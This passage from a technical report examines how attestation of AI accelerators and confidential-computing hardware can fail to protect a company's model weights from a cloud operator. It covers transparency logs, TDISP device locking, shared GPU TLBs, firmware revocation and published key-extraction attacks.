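A company can publish its software so that outsiders can find out what a hash stands for, instead of keeping the software secret and asking somebody to certify it. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests too large for a user's own device. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple commits to publishing the software image of every production version, along with measurements of all the code in a public log. Users' devices send data only to servers that can attest to running software listed in that log.

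The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but can't remove or change old ones without detection. If Apple built a special version to spy on one user, it would have to list that version publicly or the user's device would refuse to send data. A researcher can download an image, check that its hash is in the log, and look for flaws in the same software that the devices accept.

Apple requires that Private Cloud Compute contain no privileged interface that would let Apple's staff bypass its privacy protections, even during a serious outage. This is similar to requiring a closed debug port. Outsiders can look for such an interface in the published images, but nobody signs a certificate that none exists. Users therefore depend on skilled people choosing to look and reporting what they find.

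Source code is much easier to examine than a finished program. Outsiders can check that a program came from particular source code if its build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file. They compile the source themselves and compare hashes. Many builds aren't reproducible, for example because they insert the current date. With an attestable build, the verifier relies on the builder's signed report instead of repeating the build.

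Public logs can record more than code. Imamura describes a proposal by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2023) for a ledger of signed claims about source code, builds and reviews. A vendor could register its audit reports there and could not later deny them, but it could still leave out the audits that went badly.

Apple has since extended the service to hardware in Google's cloud, which makes it similar to the case of the company with the model key. *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27*, a blog post by the software firm SoftwareSeni, reports that requests sent there run on NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the transparency rules apply to every layer, from firmware to application code. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised,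 attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a false report would have to get past each of them.

Apple also uses a conventional auditor. Ernst & Young was the outside auditor for a report from Apple (2026) on the company's controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute. The report covers May 2025 to April 2026. Such a report can cover staff and procedures, which hashes don't capture.

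### What can outsiders check in accelerator firmware?

The published answers leave the customer relying on different people.

| Approach | Who connects the state to the property? | What does the customer see? | What must the customer still trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates from Sadeghi and Stüble | A third party | The property | The third party's judgment |
| Proxy from Poritz and colleagues | Certifiers that the customer accepts | A list of properties | The certifiers and the proxy |
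| 2006 protocol from Chen and colleagues | An offline issuer | The property, and that the configuration is not on a rejected list | The issuer's judgment |
| 2008 protocol from Chen and colleagues | The customer and the machine's owner | The agreed list, but not which entry applies | Its own judgment or its adviser's |
| Accelerator design from Dhar and colleagues | The vendor | The register's value and the vendor's list | The vendor's judgment |
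| Audit from Imamura | A public audit program | Hashes, audit settings and verdicts | The build and audit tools, and the TEEs' makers |
| Published software from Apple | Anyone who examines it | The software itself | That capable people examine it |

All of them also require trust in the hardware that takes and signs the measurements.

For accelerator firmware, the choice depends mainly on how much the vendor is willing to release. If the vendor publishes the source code, makes the build reproducible and documents how the chip measures the firmware, outsiders can check the whole path from source code to signed report. The Caliptra root of trust is open source, so a vendor that uses it could allow such checks for at least part of its chip.

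If the vendor publishes only the compiled firmware, outsiders can still compute its hash, provided they know which bytes the chip measures. Unless the firmware is encrypted, they can also study its machine code, which is slow but may reveal how it handles the debug port. Customers already receive some of the H100's firmware with its driver, but may not be able to read those files or match them to the GPU's measurement records.

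If a vendor releases only hashes, its customers have to take its word that the measured state has the claimed property. The vendor may have legitimate reasons to keep its code private, such as protecting trade secrets. An attestable audit or an outside laboratory could then support its claims without making the code public, but the company with the model key can't arrange either without the vendor's cooperation. It can make an independent check a condition of renting the accelerator, although a single customer may have little influence over a large chip vendor.

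## How can a valid report still leave the customer exposed?

The company can lose its model even when the accelerator's report passes every check. The operator might change a setting after the device signs the report, or the reported property might cover less than the company assumed. The firmware that enforces the property might have a flaw, someone might have stolen a key used to sign reports, or the vendor might be wrong about its own product. Researchers and vendors have published responses to all of these problems, but some responses are much stronger than others.

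### Settings that change after the check

The company needs the reported settings to stay in place as long as its weights are on the chip. Dhar and colleagues call this a persistent safe state. In their 2024 design, they try to achieve it by keeping the operator from using the interface that normally manages a device.

This works well for older accelerators, which sit behind the security controller. Neither the operator nor the devices can alter the controller's record of which devices belong to which job.

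The argument is weaker for accelerators that have their own security monitor. The paper's security analysis accepts that an operator can push bad settings to these devices and relies on the attestation report to reveal them. The report can reveal only the settings in place when the device collected its evidence. The customer therefore depends on the monitor to refuse later changes, and the paper describes no test in which an operator attempted one.

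PCIe has a more general answer, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, describes it as an optional extension that builds on PCIe's link encryption and on its method for sharing one device among several virtual machines. Each part of a device that a virtual machine can use has its own security state. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, lists the messages that move it from one state to another. With the error state included, the sequence is:

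1. **CONFIG_UNLOCKED.** This is the default. The host can set up the device, and the customer's data would not be safe on it.
2. **CONFIG_LOCKED.** A lock request freezes the configuration. The customer's virtual machine can now collect the device's certificates, measurements and settings, and check them.
3. **RUN.** A start request lets the device work with the virtual machine's private memory.
4. **ERROR.** The device enters this state if something breaks the lock or the protection of the link. It must then stop exposing the customer's data.

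A stop request returns the device to CONFIG_UNLOCKED, so the device also has to erase the customer's data before anyone can reconfigure it.

The customer has to check the device after it is locked and before it enters RUN. If the customer checked earlier, the operator could change a setting between the check and the lock. If the device went straight from the lock to RUN, it could access private memory before anybody had approved it. In a 2023 Linux mailing-list thread, *Re: TDISP enablement*, an AMD developer outlined a command that took a device through the locked state and into RUN. Another developer replied that the command should only lock the device, which should enter RUN only after the customer's virtual machine approved it. AMD's white paper on SEV-TIO, its support for TDISP, describes a similar order, in which the virtual machine retrieves the device's identity and configuration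 before trusting it with private memory.

Jason, a kernel developer, explained on another mailing list that delivering every device already locked would not work, because the driver may have to perform untrusted operations to start the device.

TDISP can also detect register changes made outside the protocol and mark the connection as no longer secure, according to persona0220's personal notes, *TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP)*. For any setting under the lock, this solves the problem of an operator switching a cache to shared an hour after the check. The customer still has to find out from the vendor which settings the lock covers, since a device might lock its memory mappings but not its cache mode.

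Dhar and colleagues don't rely on TDISP because they distrust the PCIe link encryption it builds on, and because it works only for a device attached directly to the protected host. In their data centers, accelerators sit in separate racks and connect over a network.

If a device can't lock its settings, the company can only ask for new reports. A report every five minutes would probably come too late to protect a model. A 100-gigabit network link carries at most 12.5 gigabytes a second, so an operator who gained access to a 28-gigabyte model could copy it in as little as 28 ÷ 12.5 = 2.24 seconds. Repeated attestation is more useful for protecting prompts, because a user can stop sending them as soon as a report looks wrong.

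### Properties that cover too little

NVIDIA's MIG shows how a true statement about partitioning can be incomplete. According to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), MIG gives each instance on the H100 its own ports on the chip's internal network, second-level cache banks, memory controllers, and memory buses. A customer could reasonably describe this as a partitioned cache and isolated memory.

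The instances still share part of the hardware that translates addresses. Programs use virtual addresses, and the GPU converts each one into a location in device memory. Looking up every conversion in the page tables would be slow, so the GPU keeps recent ones in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). The survey reports that Zhang and colleagues found that MIG does not securely partition the last-level TLB, and that programs in different instances can use it to pass information to each other.

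*Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), a paper from two universities and NVIDIA, also describes this TLB as shared among all instances, but focuses on speed. Each entry can hold translations for 16 neighboring 64-kilobyte pages, which together cover one megabyte of memory. The paper found that programs in different instances slow each other down by competing for entries, and that the GPU often discards an entry before using all 16 places. It proposes letting one entry serve several memory regions, which uses the space better, but tenants would still share the TLB.

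The leak is less serious for the company than it may sound, because Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate to exchange information secretly. To get the model's weights out this way, an attacker would need a program inside the company's own instance, such as a software library with a backdoor. It is harder to learn something from a program that isn't cooperating. But the covert channel shows that the boundary between instances is incomplete, and a customer could not have learned that from an entry that read "partitioned: true".

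*PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack on GPU isolation that involves the hardware's own mechanism for moving memory pages. It assumes that the attacker has no administrator rights and that each tenant has a separate MIG instance and container, though all the containers share one GPU driver. The 2024 survey also recommends checking whether MIG separates the first-level caches, the schedulers that decide which threads run next, and the processor that receives commands from the host.

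The accelerator designs by Dhar and colleagues have a similar, deliberate gap. The 2022 manifest can require a partitioned cache. The main security reason to partition a cache is to limit side channels, but both versions of the paper exclude side channels from their threat model. The 2024 version adds that an application can leak information through the pattern of its messages between devices, even if the messages are encrypted. For a customer, "cache partitioned" therefore describes one part of the hardware and doesn't guarantee that neighbors can learn nothing.

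Vendors could list exactly which structures they partition and which they leave shared. Such a list would have revealed the shared TLB to any customer who knew to look for it, but it can't cover leaks that nobody has discovered yet. Renting the whole chip, which is the normal arrangement in NVIDIA's confidential mode, avoids most of these problems because no other customers share the chip. A company that uses several GPUs may still share the machine with other customers. According to the survey, though, attacks between GPUs will probably be harder on the H100, partly because its protected mode may restrict access to another GPU's memory.

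### Flaws in the firmware that enforces a property

A device can report a setting accurately but fail to enforce it, or run code that should have failed its signature check. According to a timeline from Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode on a machine protected by SEV-SNP. Wang and colleagues cite a comparable attack on accelerators, in which malicious firmware for a small control processor could steal or alter protected data. The attack affected designs that left the accelerator's driver unprotected.

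The usual remedy is a patch with a higher security version number. Suppose the accelerator's firmware has security version 4, and the vendor learns of a serious flaw in it on 1 March. The vendor releases version 5 on 1 June, the operator finishes installing it on 20 June, and the company changes its policy to "at least 5" on 1 July. Throughout June, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, while the company's key service still accepts machines running version 4. Changing the policy on 1 June would have been safer but might have left the company with no machine to run on for almost three weeks.

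A hostile operator has no reason to update firmware promptly, so the customer has to set the minimum acceptable version itself. The customer also can't rely on a verifier's overall grade, which can be favorable even when firmware is out of date, as in the Azure draft's sample token.

The property register that Dhar and colleagues proposed in 2022 makes this step more important. Because the vendor can reuse its labels, flawed and repaired firmware can both have the value C, which stands for a closed debug port. A policy that checked only C would keep accepting the flawed version indefinitely. The company therefore needs a minimum security version or a list of acceptable firmware hashes, as well as the property.

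The reported version number may be unreliable if the flaw lets an attacker take over the firmware that reports it. DICE offers better protection because old firmware can't derive the new version's signing key, but it doesn't help if the flaw is in the hardware or code that derives the keys.

A revocation list identifies devices, keys or firmware versions that a verifier should no longer accept. Both papers by Dhar and colleagues assume that an up-to-date list is available. The 2022 preprint adds that either the operator or the customer maintains it from data signed by the manufacturer. The signature prevents a hostile operator from adding or deleting entries, but the operator could still present last month's validly signed list. The company should get the list from the manufacturer and reject one that is too old. It also has to decide whether to release the key when the manufacturer's service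 doesn't respond. Refusing is safer, but a network failure could then stop the company's work.

The company can't take back a key it has already released to a machine. CENSUS found no revocation mechanism for keys stored inside the confidential virtual machines it evaluated. If the company learns of a flaw on Tuesday, it can withhold its key from new machines, but a machine that received the key on Monday still has it. The company could encrypt the model with a new key for future use, but this would not protect a copy that somebody had already decrypted.

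### Stolen keys and forged evidence

Customers trust a signed report because they assume that only a genuine chip has the signing key. In 2025, researchers announced several physical attacks that cast doubt on this assumption for server processors. Intel (2025) says that WireTap and Battering RAM involved its third-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that another attack, TEE.fail, had followed within weeks. It affects machines with the newer DDR5 memory, including those with Intel's Xeon 6 processors.

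Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", which marks a machine as fully trusted. With these keys they could sign false reports for both SGX and TDX. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to stop earlier attacks.

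The consequences extended to GPUs. The researchers didn't need to steal a GPU's key, because they could present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They did this with two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for using a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

An operator with a stolen processor key could deceive the company in the running example in the same way. The GPU's report would be genuine, with debugging disabled and secure boot on, but it would describe a GPU that never receives the model. The operator would forge the processor's report, including the temporary public key that the company uses to encrypt its reply. The key service would then send the model key to unprotected software.

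Protecting the attestation keys would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also extracted an application's own private key directly from an SGX enclave, without attacking the attestation system. An operator might let a genuine report through and then read the model key from the host's memory in the same way.

Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations, SC Media reports. Intel says that physical attacks of this type are outside what its products are meant to stop, and according to Chuang and colleagues, AMD takes the same view. Chuang and colleagues blame a change in memory encryption that increased protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte on server processors but removed some protections that SGX had on PCs. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the encryption hardware, so the researchers expect machines to remain vulnerable for the foreseeable future.

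The makers' position is consistent, because they designed these processors for data centers and rely on the operator for physical security. Chuang and colleagues therefore advise users to make sure they trust their cloud. For the company with the model key, this defeats part of the purpose of attestation. The company can still use attestation to guard against a remote intruder or an administrator who can't enter the data center, but not against an operator willing to modify its own servers.

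By 2026, some blockchain services that use TEEs were adopting two new checks. One verifies that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, and the other accepts only particular processors known to be in safe places. These checks help when the likely attacker is a stranger with a server at home. Imamura makes a similar point about cloud providers, which control access to their buildings and often keep the locations secret. But the company already knows that its rented accelerator is in the operator's data center, and the operator is the party it wants to guard against.

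Accelerators that don't depend on a trusted host avoid part of the problem. In the Graphcore and Huawei prototypes, customers attest the accelerator directly, so an attacker with a stolen Intel or AMD key would still have to extract the accelerator's own key to obtain their secrets.

### An enclosure that detects tampering

Dhar and colleagues include physical attacks in their threat model. In both versions of their design, a sealed container holds the security controller and the older accelerators. According to the 2024 paper, a microcontroller uses pressure and vibration sensors to detect tampering. If it detects a break-in, the equipment resets and erases the customer's data before anyone can reach it.

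Data travels unencrypted between the accelerators and the controller inside the container, but the controller encrypts whatever it sends to protected machines outside. The microcontroller provides evidence that it started securely and has monitored the container continuously. The controller adds this evidence to the job's attestation report, so the customer can check the container's state much as it would check a debug port.

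TEE.fail exposes a weakness outside the container. Every job also needs a protected host processor, which holds the secret key for communicating with the controller, so an operator who could read the host's secrets would not have to open the container. The 2022 preprint assumes that hardware such as SGX's memory encryption protects this processor from physical attacks, and the 2024 paper relies on memory encryption and integrity protection. The 2024 prototype uses an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, one of the technologies that TEE.fail defeated.

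The host could go into a sealed container too, but the operator would have to erase a job whenever it opened the container for repairs. The experiments measured speed and scale but did not test resistance to a break-in, so there is little evidence about how well the sensors would stop a skilled attacker.

Accelerators with their own TEE stay outside the container too. Wang and colleagues consider the physical threat to stacked memory such as HBM minimal, because it is built into the same package as the chip, but they regard GDDR memory on a circuit board as exposed unless the accelerator encrypts it. They found that missing memory encryption affected 30 of the 51 designs they surveyed, and concluded that designers underestimate physical attackers. The H100's HBM makes its weights harder to reach, but doesn't protect the host processor that receives the model key.

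### A vendor that is mistaken, dishonest or under orders

The vendor certifies its devices' keys, so it could also certify a key for software that only imitates an accelerator. That software could put any property in its report, and every signature would still be valid. A government could order a vendor to certify such a key for use against one target without changing any product that other customers use, though an honest mistake is more likely.

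Outside audits, public logs and a second root of trust can limit the damage, but switching vendors may not be practical. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 44 accelerators used in the designs they surveyed had no attestation. Only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had complete attestation, and only on particular accelerators.

A combined check can also require the customer to trust more companies. Wang and colleagues examined a setup in which Intel's service handles evidence from both an Intel processor and an H100. Everyone involved then has to trust Intel fully, and its service may see the accelerator's identity, firmware details and security policies. They recommend separating the two attestations or using cryptography to hide the sensitive parts. But separate attestations make it harder to confirm that both chips are in the same machine, a weakness that TEE.fail exploited.

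### Which failures do code hashes share?

Code-hash attestation has most of the same weaknesses. Someone with a stolen signing key can forge a firmware hash as easily as a debug entry, and a dishonest vendor can publish false reference values. A correct hash doesn't reveal an undiscovered flaw in the firmware, and it becomes outdated if an operator replaces the firmware after start-up.

Changes made after the report are a more frequent problem for properties than for firmware hashes. Firmware usually changes only when somebody installs an update, while an operator may resize partitions or adjust settings every day. But a company that checked only hashes would be no safer, because it would not have known the settings even when the report was made.

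Disagreement about definitions mostly affects property claims. A vendor might call an accelerator "partitioned" when it has divided the second-level cache but left the TLB shared. With a hash, the customer only checks whether it matches the expected value. The customer can still read too much into a match, but a hash contains no claim about isolation.

Property claims also add steps that can go wrong. The firmware must read the right setting and record the right label, the vendor must list the resulting value correctly, and the customer must match that value to its own policy. A mistake in any of these steps could make an open debug port appear closed, even if the firmware hash is correct and the signing key hasn't been stolen.
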